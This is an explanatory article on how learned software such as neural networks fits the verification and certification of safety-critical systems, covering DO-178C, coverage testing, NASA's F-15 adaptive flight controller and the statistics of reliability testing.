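# Machine-learned software in safety-critical systems: verification, validation and the liability of human operators

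## How safety-critical software is approved, and why learned software does not fit

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or seriously injure people, such as an airliner's flight controls, a car's brakes, or a pump that meters a drug into a patient's vein. Software now runs most of these systems, and regulators want evidence that it is safe before anyone depends on it. Aviation engineers have been working out what that evidence should look like since the early 1980s, but for programs that people write line by line from a specification. Developers of a learned component instead collect example inputs with the right answers, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers in a general formula until its outputs fit the examples. The result can outperform anything an engineer could write by hand, particularly at recognising images, but it comes without much of the evidence that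 regulators know how to judge.

Responsibility for such a system usually falls on more than one party. The developer builds it, the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use, and the operator is the person who uses or supervises it while it runs. For an autopilot these are typically an avionics company, an airline and a pilot. One party can hold two roles, as when a doctor in solo practice buys and uses diagnostic software. Producing the evidence for approval is mostly the developer's job.

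### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that software meets its stated requirements, and validation means checking that the requirements and the finished system are right for the real use. For example, the specification for a car's anti-lock braking controller might require it to release a wheel's brake within ten milliseconds when that wheel turns more than 20 per cent slower than the car is travelling. To verify the software, an engineer would feed it wheel speeds on either side of 20 per cent and time the valve. On deep gravel, however, a locked wheel ploughs up a wedge of stones that helps to stop the car, so a controller that meets the requirement perfectly can lengthen the stop. It passes verification but fails validation on gravel, and more testing against the requirement would never reveal the problem because the requirement itself is wrong.

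A safety claim therefore needs a stated scope, which engineers call the operating domain. This is the set of conditions (places, weather, speeds, inputs) in which they intend the system to work. The braking team could exclude gravel from the domain, or include it and write a second rule for it, but either way someone makes that decision and records it.

### Severity and the one-in-a-billion target

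In aviation, the amount of evidence required depends on how bad a failure would be. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, lists five classes of failure and the highest probability the agency will normally accept for each. The most severe class is catastrophic failure, which causes multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft. Its probability has to be on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or lower.

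That figure dates from the 1960s, when British regulators drew up the rules for Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that a tenth of them came from the aircraft's systems, which gave a ceiling of one in ten million per flight hour for all system failures. Analysing every hazard jointly proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred distinct ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of one in a billion. The target therefore applies to each failure condition, not to the aircraft as a whole. The FAA has kept the number because the safety achieved in service has been acceptable, but it warns that meeting the number is not enough, because no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

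Probabilities of this kind suit parts that wear out, but a software mistake is there from the first day and shows whenever the wrong combination of inputs arrives. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a NASA guide for people who assess flight software, states that the statistical methods used for physical devices do not apply to software. Testing every input is impossible for complex systems, so the FAA instead accepts development assurance, a disciplined process for finding mistakes that becomes more rigorous with the severity of the possible failure. Even for software built under the strictest process, the FAA accepts the process in place of a calculation that the software fails less than once in a billion hours.

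Flight software is approved under DO-178C. The American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed this standard in 2011 to succeed the editions of 1982, 1985 and 1992. It assigns each piece of software an assurance level, from A to E, according to the worst effect a malfunction could have.

| Worst effect of failure | Accepted probability per flight hour | Level | What tests must cover in the code's structure |
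|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths | about 1 in 1,000,000,000 | A | every statement, every decision, and each condition's separate effect |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 1 in 10,000,000 | B | every statement and every decision |
| Major: much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 | C | every statement |
| Minor: slightly smaller safety margins | about 1 in 1,000 | D | nothing |
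| No safety effect | no limit | E | nothing; the standard has no objectives at this level |

The standards for cars (ISO 26262) and medical devices (IEC 62304) use different grades, but both require more rigorous development for more dangerous software.

### From requirement to code and back

A DO-178C project starts with what the aircraft system needs from the software. Developers refine those needs into high-level requirements, then into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from, then into source code and finally into the program that runs on the aircraft. In the braking example, a high-level requirement sets the 20 per cent threshold. A low-level one might be to subtract wheel speed from car speed, divide the result by car speed, and repeat the calculation every five milliseconds.

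Traceability is the record that links each level to the ones above and below it. It lets someone start from any requirement and find its code and tests, or start from a line of code and find the requirement that explains it. Some design choices do not trace to a higher-level requirement. For example, the braking formula divides by car speed, so the programmer has to decide what happens when the car is standing still and its speed is zero. DO-178C calls such additions derived requirements, and developers must give them to the people doing the safety assessment, since a sensible-looking fix can create a hazard elsewhere.

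Testers write their tests from the requirements, then measure structural coverage, meaning how much of the code those tests ran. Code that never ran points to a missing test, a missing requirement, or a function that nobody asked for, and each needs a different remedy. Hayhurst and colleagues explain that writing a test to match the unexecuted code would defeat the purpose, because the expected answer would then come from the code being tested.

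The strictest measure, for level A, is modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. Suppose one valve serves both rear wheels, and the program opens it when A and (B or C) is true, where A means the car is moving, B means the left wheel is slipping and C means the right wheel is slipping. Running every statement takes a single test in which the valve opens. Seeing the decision come out both ways takes two, but those two might never vary C, and the tests would pass even if the programmer had forgotten the right wheel. MC/DC requires a demonstration that each condition, changed on its own, changes the outcome. Four tests are enough:

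| Test | A: moving | B: left slipping | C: right slipping | Valve opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | true | false | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | true | yes |
| 4 | false | true | false | no |

Tests 1 and 4 differ only in A, tests 1 and 2 only in B, and tests 2 and 3 only in C. In general, MC/DC needs at least n + 1 tests for a decision with n conditions, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues report two decisions with 36 or more conditions in software from five level A airborne systems. Trying every combination of 36 inputs at a hundred tests a second would take about 22 years, while MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests.

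MC/DC measures only how thoroughly code is tested, so faulty code can still satisfy it. Suppose the programmer leaves out the brackets, and the computer evaluates the line as (A and B) or C. All four tests above still give the expected answers and satisfy MC/DC on the faulty code. The fault appears when the car is stationary and the right-hand sensor wrongly reports a slip, which opens the valve and releases the brake. Replacing test 4 with that case (A false, B false, C true) keeps full coverage and catches the mistake. A tester working from a requirement that the valve must stay shut at standstill has good reason to try this case, which is why the standard puts requirements first and coverage second.

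Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, reconstructed for the FAA the reasoning implicit in DO-178C. For Level D, the least demanding level with any objectives, the argument is that the high-level requirements properly refine what the system needs and that the finished program satisfies them. A separate assessment covers whether those needs are themselves safe. In many places, they found no stated reason why meeting a given group of objectives should be sufficient. The case for DO-178C therefore seems to rest heavily on its service record, which does not cover software built in another way. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, describe the resulting problem for learned components, which need certification before they can fly, while the practices on which to base certification come from flying.

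### A small network on the same ladder

The best slip threshold depends on the road, so suppose the braking team replaces the fixed 20 per cent with a small neural network that estimates grip. It takes the last twenty wheel-speed readings, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and returns one number, near 0 for ice and near 1 for dry asphalt. Its whole program is one formula:

$$g(x) = c + \sum_{j=1}^{16} v_j \max\left(0,\; b_j + \sum_{i=1}^{20} w_{ij} x_i\right)$$

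Each of the sixteen units in the middle adds up the readings with its own weights and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. There are 353 adjustable numbers in all. The team records 50,000 stops, measures the true grip for each, and runs a training procedure that adjusts these numbers until the average error is small.

Learned software first fails to fit the approval process at the requirements. The team can write a high-level requirement, for example that the estimate of grip must be within 0.1 of the true value in 98 per cent of stops. But it has no low-level requirements to code from, because recorded stops have replaced them. A written rule covers every input of a certain kind, whereas 50,000 examples specify the answer only for those examples, and training determines the rest. If the recordings include no wet cobblestones, the team has no rule for them, but the network will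 still return an estimate.

Luettig and colleagues point out that when a network succeeds 98 per cent of the time, a safety assessor has to know that the remaining 2 per cent does no harm, on new inputs as well as on the test set. Failures scattered at random over all stops might be tolerable, but if they all fall on one kind of road, the network does not work there, and the average hides this. Luettig and colleagues also observe that a learned component's performance holds for the distribution of its data, which may be narrower than the operating domain. For example, the domain may be "paved roads in all weathers" when every recording comes from one dry autumn.

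Traceability fails next. None of the 353 numbers, such as the weight between the seventh reading and the third unit, can be traced to a particular requirement, because training adjusted them all together to fit all the stops. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023) notes that such parameters matter at least as much as the code that processes them and that nobody can read their meaning directly. In ordinary software an unexplained line of code is a warning sign, whereas here every weight is unexplained. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) sets out a way round the problem, which is to treat the trained model itself as the low-level requirements and trace the running code to the model. This makes the code traceable, but reviewers must also check low-level requirements for accuracy,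 consistency and traceability to the level above, and the paper finds that human review cannot do this for an incomprehensible model.

Structural coverage has the opposite defect, because the network meets it too easily. The code is a pair of loops around one comparison, which tests for a negative sum. A single stop that leaves one unit positive and another negative runs every statement and takes the comparison both ways, which is all that even MC/DC requires for a decision with one condition. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, also point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that one test case can give 100 per cent coverage. Yet the sixteen units can be on or off in up to 65,536 combinations, the formula behaves differently in each, and one test covers only one of them.

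*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reported that it was still unclear how to extend standards such as DO-178C to neural networks. Researchers have tried counting neurons as if they were lines of code, but studies cited by Luettig and colleagues found that this does not cover behaviour in the same way. They still listed how much testing is enough as an open question in 2024. Counting branches gives some information about an ordinary program's behaviour because much of that behaviour depends on them, whereas a network's behaviour depends on its numerical parameters.

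The last difficulty is that a small change to the input can change a network's output sharply, and nobody knows in advance where this will happen. Ordinary software also jumps, but at thresholds that somebody wrote, so a tester who knows that a warning sounds above 2,500 feet tries 2,499, 2,500 and 2,501. Suppose that near some input to the network, each of the twenty readings affects the output with a slope of 2, some upwards and some downwards. If every reading shifts by 0.01 in the unfavourable direction, the estimate moves by 20 × 2 × 0.01 = 0.4, enough to turn wet asphalt at 0.6 into packed snow at 0.2. If each reading were equally likely to shift up or down by 0.01, all twenty would shift the wrong way about once in a million trials, so a tester who only adds random noise will probably report that the network is stable.

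### Frozen models and models that learn in service

All of this assumes that the 353 numbers stay fixed once training ends. In a frozen model they do, so the same input always gives the same output, and the model tested in the laboratory is the one used on the road. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that such outputs are not random. A model that learns in service keeps adjusting its numbers after approval, so after the first adjustment it is no longer the version that the engineers tested. The FAA calls the frozen kind "learned" AI and the other "learning" AI, and is concentrating its first approvals on the frozen kind.

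A network that is frozen once approved can become inaccurate because roads, tyres and sensors change. Engineers call this data drift. Luettig and colleagues compare it to a hardware failure because it occurs unpredictably over time, though ageing is not the only cause. The natural remedy is to retrain the network on newer data, but changing certified aviation software means certifying it again, which is slow and expensive. Developers therefore have to either keep a fixed model that may become inaccurate or get approval for each new one.

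### The official list of gaps

The aviation industry set these problems down formally in April 2021. A joint committee of SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE published a Statement of Concerns, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), which checks existing software, hardware and system standards against the way developers build learned components. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise its concerns under six heads:

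- Existing assurance methods do not address specifications made of data, or the uncertainty that comes with them.
- Data-driven development upsets the usual ways of capturing requirements, tracing them and representing a design.
- Gaps and errors in the training data can produce unintended behaviour.
- Conventional checks are worse at predicting and detecting such behaviour.
- Designers and users may be unable to interpret or justify what the system does.
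- Conventional software around the learned component has to cope with its statistical uncertainty.

The braking network illustrates most of these, and the last is easy to overlook. The valve logic downstream can be free of errors and validly verified, with every line traced and MC/DC complete, and still release the brakes at the wrong moment because the grip estimate was wrong.

There is some disagreement about how bad the mismatch is. Gariel and colleagues write that processes such as DO-178 cannot be applied to neural networks. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the Statement of Concerns concludes more mildly that traditional methods are not sufficient on their own, and both the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) have endorsed the concerns. The milder version looks right, because the loops that multiply and add are ordinary code that developers can verify with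 traditional methods. The committee behind the Statement later drafted a standard for the learned part. The draft in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) admits only models that do not adapt in service, and only at level C or below.

What a developer can show today depends heavily on the software's level. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) goes through the DO-178C objectives one by one for a level C network that identifies runway signs. A test data set can serve as evidence that the network meets its stated requirements. The objectives that depend on the inside of the software are hard to meet. Developers cannot practically identify derived requirements, no relevant measure exists for test coverage of low-level requirements, and the analysis leaves out statement coverage because it would not be representative. For several of these objectives, the paper notes that EASA's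 guidance on learned systems contains no equivalent. Omitting them may be sensible, but then nobody performs those checks, and other evidence has to catch the mistakes they used to catch. The serious problems start at level C, where a failure can already injure people. They nearly disappear at level D, because DO-178C requires neither low-level requirements nor structural coverage there, and a learned component can pass tests against high-level requirements.

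## Why learned components were kept to advisory and supervised roles

By about 2000, neural networks were used in medicine, industrial process control and defence, but typically only in advisory roles. Kurd and Kelly report in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* (2003) that this was because nobody had produced a convincing safety argument for anything more. They cite an extensive review of these uses that Paulo Lisboa wrote in 2001 for the UK Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator.

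An advisory network needs a lower assurance level because a person decides whether to act on its suggestions. A wrong output from a network that moves an aircraft's controls could cause a crash. If the same output only appears on a display, and a pilot with working instruments can reject it, the worst effect may be some extra workload, and assurance level D may be enough. The lower level is justified only if the pilot notices the errors.

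In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration approved PAPNET in 1995, and laboratories used it to recheck cervical smears that a technician had already read as normal. Its neural network selected images of the most abnormal-looking cells, and a person examined the images and decided whether to go back to the slide. If the network missed a cancerous cell, the patient was no worse off than after the first reading alone, provided that the first readers stayed as careful as before. The developer therefore had to show that a second look found cases the first had missed, which is much easier than showing that a network can read smears by itself.

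IEC 61508, the general standard for safety functions in electrical and electronic control systems, grades those functions by integrity level and advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at the higher levels. Aviation has its own standards, but in the same period NASA used a neural network for that purpose, to correct for faults in flight.

Developers could already show that their networks performed well on average. Kurd and Kelly describe ways of improving that performance, such as training several different networks and combining their answers, but none of these let an analyst work out what function each network computed. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For highly critical systems, Kurd and Kelly hold that it needs analysis as well as tests, because someone has to identify the hazardous outputs and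 show what prevents them. They proposed four criteria for a network:

- It computes the intended function, or a part of it that is safe to use alone.
- Its behaviour stays predictable and repeatable, even while it is learning.
- It tolerates faulty inputs.
- It never creates a hazardous output.

They left the detailed arguments for meeting these criteria to later work.

### The neural network on NASA's F-15

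The largest attempt to let a neural network act on an aircraft's controls was the Intelligent Flight Control System programme, which NASA ran with Boeing from 1999 to 2009 on a heavily modified F-15 fighter. It aimed to help pilots keep control of a damaged aircraft. An ordinary flight controller uses fixed numbers for how strongly the aircraft responds to each control surface, and some of these become wrong when a surface jams or breaks off.

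*Neural Network-based Flight Control Systems* (Emami, Castaldi and Banazadeh, 2022) describes two phases. In the first, engineers trained networks on the ground to estimate those response numbers and flew them in 1999. In the second, they added a network that corrected the estimates during flight, and flew it in 2003. But the flight controller did not use the corrected estimates, so the network that learned in flight did not have even an advisory role.

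In the second phase, which began flying in 2006, the network's output did reach the controls. The pilot's stick movement first went to a reference model, a short set of equations for how a well-behaved aircraft would respond. The controller calculated the surface movements that should produce this response, and conventional feedback corrected some of the difference between the desired and the actual motion. The network then added a further correction, $U_{ad}$. Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009), in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, give the rule for it, which in standard notation is:

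$$U_{ad} = W^{T}B_a, \qquad \dot{W} = -G\,\big(Z B_a + L\,|Z|\,W\big)$$

$B_a$ is a list of numbers calculated from sensor readings and control commands, and $W$ holds the weights that multiply them. The signal $Z$ comes from the gap between desired and actual motion, so the weights keep changing while a gap remains. $G$ sets how fast they change. The term with $L$ pulls them back towards zero, which helps limit their growth.

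The designers had a mathematical proof that the weights and the tracking error would stay within bounds. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues explain in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* that proofs of this type do not give the size of the bounds or the time the system takes to reach them. An error can stay within bounds and still be too large for the pilot to manage, and a network that helps to fly an aircraft may have only a few seconds to learn something useful.

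### How NASA contained it

NASA restricted what the network could do because nobody could prove that it would behave correctly. The team tested it between 15,000 and 35,000 feet and below the speed of sound. The aircraft returned to conventional control if it left the permitted range of height and speed, or if it exceeded set limits on its angles, turning rates or acceleration. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that engaging the network with a simulated failure could take 14 switch and button presses. The control room cleared each selection beforehand and checked it afterwards. The pilot had three ways to disengage the system.

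A pilot may react too slowly to the worst failure. The network ran on a single computer, whereas the basic flight-control system had four channels, so the team had to plan for a "hardover", a false command that drives a control surface rapidly in one direction and holds it there. The pilots required that switching the network off never add more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways, where 1 g is the normal pull of gravity.

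The first safety monitor did not meet this requirement. It disengaged the network when the aircraft crossed a limit, and Larson and colleagues found in simulation that this came too late. After a pitch-up hardover, the monitor tripped at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. After a roll hardover, the monitor never tripped because the sideways acceleration stayed below its limit, even though the pilots found that acceleration unacceptable.

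The engineers replaced it with a "floating limiter", which keeps a moving window around the network's command. Inside the window, the command can change as fast as the control surfaces can follow. The window moves slowly, so a command that keeps going in one direction soon reaches the edge. The limiter then slows the command to the window's pace, stops the learning and starts a timer. If the command is still at the edge after a quarter of a second in roll or yaw, or a tenth of a second in pitch, conventional control takes over. With the floating limiter, the same pitch hardover peaked at about 2.3 g.

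To find out whether the airframe would survive, the team simulated each test manoeuvre repeatedly, inserting a hardover half a second later in each run. A 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. If any run exceeded 80 per cent of the structure's design load, they flew the manoeuvre only if further analysis with recorded pilot inputs cleared it. Without the limiter, one simulated failure put more than 200 per cent of the design load on the forward fuselage.

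The limiter works the same way regardless of why the network issued a command, so engineers could design and test it as ordinary software. However, in some simulations of the largest failures, when help mattered most, it disengaged the network almost at once. This stopped happening when the team replaced the scripted stick movements with recordings of human pilots, who compensated for the reduced stability themselves.

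### What the verification team could check

NASA's Dryden centre, which flew the F-15, wanted a method for evaluating the network well before the first flight. *Knowledge-Based Aircraft Automation* (Broderick, 1997) provided one by extending NASA's standard process for software. *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumman, 2002) is a fuller guide that concentrates on the pre-trained networks of the first phase, whose weights stay fixed. Engineers can look for gaps in the wind-tunnel data, check the outputs between data points for unexpected jumps, and confirm that loading the network onto the aircraft has not altered its weights. The guide does not attempt a full method for networks that learn in flight, and describes that as a subject of continuing research at NASA.

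The second-phase software still went through a conventional process. Larson and colleagues describe a plan of written requirements, each with a scripted test that a test conductor and a witness marked as pass or fail. To check that the software did not change between design and flight, the team ran the same case in the original design tool, in the C code generated from it, and on the flight hardware. Such tests can establish that the aircraft runs the learning rule as designed, but not, in general, what the weights will be ten seconds after a failure that nobody anticipated. For that, the team relied on piloted simulations and flights with selected failures, and Bomben and colleagues note that only a small subset of roughly 450 possible configurations were tested.

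Jacklin and colleagues explain that more testing would not have closed this gap. The learning rule is deterministic, so the same inputs and starting weights always lead to the same result. But because it reduces error step by step, it can settle on a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall, and which solution it finds depends on where it starts. A pilot may switch the system on at any moment in a flight, so nobody can guarantee that it starts from the conditions used in testing.

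### Mixed results and simpler controllers

The flights gave some support to both enthusiasts and sceptics. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that the network generally improved the aircraft's pitch response during a simulated failure of one horizontal tail surface. But it also made part of the pilot's job harder, because the aircraft tended toward pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's movements fall out of step and reinforce each other. The team flew an improved version in 2008, and Emami and colleagues report that it did significantly better. The aircraft last flew on 30 January 2009 (Bosworth, 2009, *Integrated Resilient Aircraft Control Project*).

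The programme showed that the design was complex and behaved unpredictably in unexpected flight and fault conditions (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026, *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control*), and both problems counted against putting such controllers on crewed aircraft. In April 2009 NASA asked industry and universities for ideas for the next flight experiments, and in August it held a workshop in Chicago to discuss the replies. The first of three priorities to emerge was simple but effective adaptive controllers, because these would be easier to verify and validate (Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues, *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*).

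The simplest controller that NASA then tried, on an F-18, had in effect one adjustable number for pitch and one for roll. The engineers assumed that a simpler design would cost less to verify and be more acceptable to manufacturers, airlines and certification authorities. To them, complexity meant anything that made the controller harder to analyse, such as hand-tuned settings, which can interact unexpectedly.

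In piloted simulation, the simplest version coped very well with the kinds of change its equations allowed for. But when the change was of another kind, or the pilot made rapid commands, it kept adjusting until the control surfaces could no longer keep up and the aircraft became unstable. Because the controller had only two adjustable numbers, the engineers could see what had gone wrong. They added terms to damp the adjustment, which made the controller more complex again.

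Another obstacle was that regulators already accepted an alternative to learned control, called gain scheduling. Engineers calculate controller settings in advance for various speeds and altitudes, and the flight computer selects among them. Jacklin and colleagues recommend learning only where nobody can predict the aircraft's behaviour, such as after damage. Learned control was also hardest to approve in those cases, because nobody can write a precise requirement or test every condition.

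### Research on networks that engineers could check

Many researchers responded by giving networks narrower jobs or by building tools to examine them. *Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications* (Hull, Ward and Zakrzewski, 2002) covers networks that replace lookup tables, which are stored grids of values that controllers consult. This solves the problem of missing requirements, because the table already gives the right answer for every input and the network only has to reproduce it.

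They then bounded the network's error for all possible inputs, using a Lipschitz constant, which is a limit on how steeply a function can change. The simplest form of the idea has one input. Suppose an engineer compares the network with the table at points spaced $h$ apart and finds a largest error of $E$. If the network's slope never exceeds $K_f$ and the table's never exceeds $K_t$, then at every input, checked or not,

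$$\text{error} \le E + (K_f + K_t)\,\frac{h}{2}$$

because no input is more than $h/2$ from a checked point. With both slopes limited to 3, a spacing of 0.01 and a largest measured error of 0.02, the error can never exceed 0.02 + 6 × 0.005 = 0.05. The guarantee becomes expensive as inputs multiply. A hundred points per input means ten thousand checks for two inputs and a hundred million for four, which is acceptable for most lookup tables and hopeless for a camera image. Hull and colleagues wrote that a tool based on their methods was going through qualification with the FAA. Modern network verifiers pursue the same kind of guarantee for larger networks.

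Rule extraction tries to recover a readable program from a trained network, in the form of statements such as "if the airspeed is below 100 knots and the flaps are down, then the output lies between two given values". Kurd and Kelly distinguish methods that read the rules off individual neurons and weights from methods that only observe which outputs follow from which inputs. They think the second kind is too weak for a safety argument because the network remains a black box. Jacklin and colleagues add that extracted rules are no use for judging a network that keeps learning in service, because the rules describe the network as it was when they were extracted.

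NASA built a monitor for those networks, the Confidence Tool, which estimates the uncertainty of a network's output while the network is running. When Gupta, Guenther and colleagues tested it on the F-15 simulator, the estimated uncertainty was low in normal flight, rose sharply when they introduced a failure of the canards (the small control surfaces ahead of the wings), and fell again as the network adapted. A controller could use this signal to stop or restart the learning. But Jacklin and colleagues warn that the tool cannot distinguish the best solution from one that is only better than its neighbours, so low uncertainty may mean that the network has settled on a poor solution.

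The most lasting restriction was to freeze the weights, which the draft aviation standard of 2025 still requires. Kurd and Kelly suggest allowing a network to learn during development but not after deployment, so that later changes cannot invalidate the safety argument. They recognise that such limits can reduce performance too much. For the F-15, freezing the weights would have defeated the whole purpose of the second phase, since a frozen network cannot learn to fly an aircraft that has just lost part of its tail.

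### Missing evidence or fear of liability

Liability may be another reason for keeping a person in charge. If a doctor or pilot makes the final decision, the developer can argue that this person should answer for it, and a company might prefer that position however good its evidence was. The engineering literature of the period does not document this motive. Kurd and Kelly say learned components were limited to advisory roles because they lacked a safety argument. Gupta and colleagues say a key limit on using neural networks in safety-critical systems is the difficulty of showing that their outputs will be reliable in routine use. They also attribute reluctance to high risks and development costs, but neither paper discusses who would pay for an accident.

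If developers kept a human supervisor because they lacked evidence about the network, we would expect them to remove the supervisor once they can prove enough about it. If they were mainly avoiding liability, they would have reason to keep the supervisor even then. Liability is an unlikely explanation for the F-15, because NASA pilots were flying a NASA experiment and the precautions addressed a specific physical danger. For commercial products such as PAPNET, either motive could have led to the same design.

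## How much testing can show

Engineers who cannot explain how a network works can still run it many times and count its failures. This method works on any software because it needs only inputs, outputs and a way to recognize a failure. But the safer a system has to be, the longer the testing takes.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial, where a trial might be an hour of flight or a mile of driving, and no trial affects the next. The probability of $n$ trials in a row without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. A dangerous system can get through a short test by luck. The tester therefore chooses a confidence level $C$ and makes the test long enough that a system with a failure probability of $p$ or worse would pass with a probability of at most $1-C$:

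$$(1-p)^n \le 1-C \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{-\ln(1-C)}{p}$$

The last step works because $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$ when $p$ is small. At 95 per cent confidence the numerator is about 3, so a claim of less than one failure in a thousand needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. The 95 per cent means that a system with a failure rate of exactly one in a thousand would fail at least once in about 95 out of 100 such tests. It does not mean that the system being tested has a 95 per cent chance of being safe.

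For aviation's one-in-a-billion target, the rule requires three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years for a single aircraft. Showing that driverless cars are as safe as human drivers takes less testing. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, starts from the 2013 US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to support the claim that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

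That is the best case. By the same reasoning, a single death during the test raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Stronger claims cost far more, as Kalra and Paddock's figures at 95 per cent confidence show:

| Claim to support | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than this, with no such event in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
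| Rate known to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20 per cent better than human drivers, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

### Why debugging and faster testing do not close the gap

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA calculated how long it would take to test an aircraft system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. On average, one copy would run for 1.14 million years before its first failure, and a test of 10,000 copies would still take 114 years.

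Engineers can predict a program's final failure rate by fixing each bug as it appears, fitting a curve to the falling failure rate, and extrapolating. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 over six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

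Engineers can also test faster than real time. A system that acts once a day and takes a tenth of a second to test could in theory reach the target in 1.3 years. But a flight controller takes ten or more inputs every second, and its computer usually can't process them much faster than that.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using a Bayesian method, in which an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. If the assessor starts with no useful belief, a system that has run for $t_0$ hours without failing has a probability of $t_0/(t_0+t)$ of running for another $t$ hours without failing. This probability is one half when $t = t_0$, so a system needs a billion hours of failure-free operation to have an even chance of running for another billion.

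Debugging slows down because the bugs that cause frequent failures appear first, so each later bug takes longer to find and removing it helps less. In test data from a command and control system, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and nothing limits how bad that fault is.

The target is not as strict as it may seem. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at one failure in a billion hours for a single critical system, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft contains many critical systems.

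### What earlier evidence can add

An assessor who has good reason to trust a system before testing can accept a shorter test. Littlewood and Strigini show that the developer's record gives limited help in establishing that trust. If a development method has succeeded on all $n$ of its previous products and the assessor knows nothing else, the probability that it succeeds on the next is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Eight successes out of eight give a probability of 90 per cent, far below the confidence needed in aviation.

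Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, put numbers on prior belief for cars. The assessor states only a probability $\theta$ that the car already meets an engineering goal, a death rate of $\varepsilon$ per mile. The method then takes the least favourable set of beliefs that fits this statement. If the test produces no deaths, the worst case is that all the remaining probability sits on a rate just above the claimed limit $p$, where testing has most trouble ruling it out. Confidence of 95 per cent means odds of 19 to 1, so the miles required are

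$$n = \frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{19(1-\theta)}{\theta}\right)$$

If the goal is a car 100 times safer than human drivers but the claim being tested is only that it matches them, an assessor who starts out 90 per cent sure that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death to support the claim. An assessor who starts out 10 per cent sure needs 476 million. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million is between the two. For an assessor who starts out 95 per cent sure, the formula gives zero miles, because that assessor was already sure enough of the claim before the test.

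The reduction in testing is therefore only as well justified as the prior belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a high $\theta$ could come from simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a stop, which engineers can verify by conventional means. They note that engineers cannot prove that the design of the learned software at the core of the car is correct. The evidence that shortens the test therefore comes mostly from the simple subsystems, which were not the main safety concern.

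### Retraining, new places and poor records

All these calculations assume that the trials are a fair sample of real use and that the system stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a failure rate belongs to a program in a particular environment, so a rate measured on dry roads does not carry over to snow. Even a fair sample can miss rare events. A situation that arises once in a billion miles has about a three-in-four chance of never appearing in 275 million miles of testing.

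Developers of learned systems repeatedly break the second condition by retraining. The model from 2020 also covers this case. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor is 99 per cent sure that the new one is no worse. The new version then needs about 19 million miles of its own without a death. If the assessor is only 80 per cent sure, it needs 170 million, more than the old version needed. This is because the assessor's strong belief about the engineering goal applied to the old version, while the belief that the new one is probably no worse is weaker. The same figures apply to moving an unchanged car to a new city. Even 80 per cent confidence is hard to justify by inspecting a retrained network, since training may have altered every weight.

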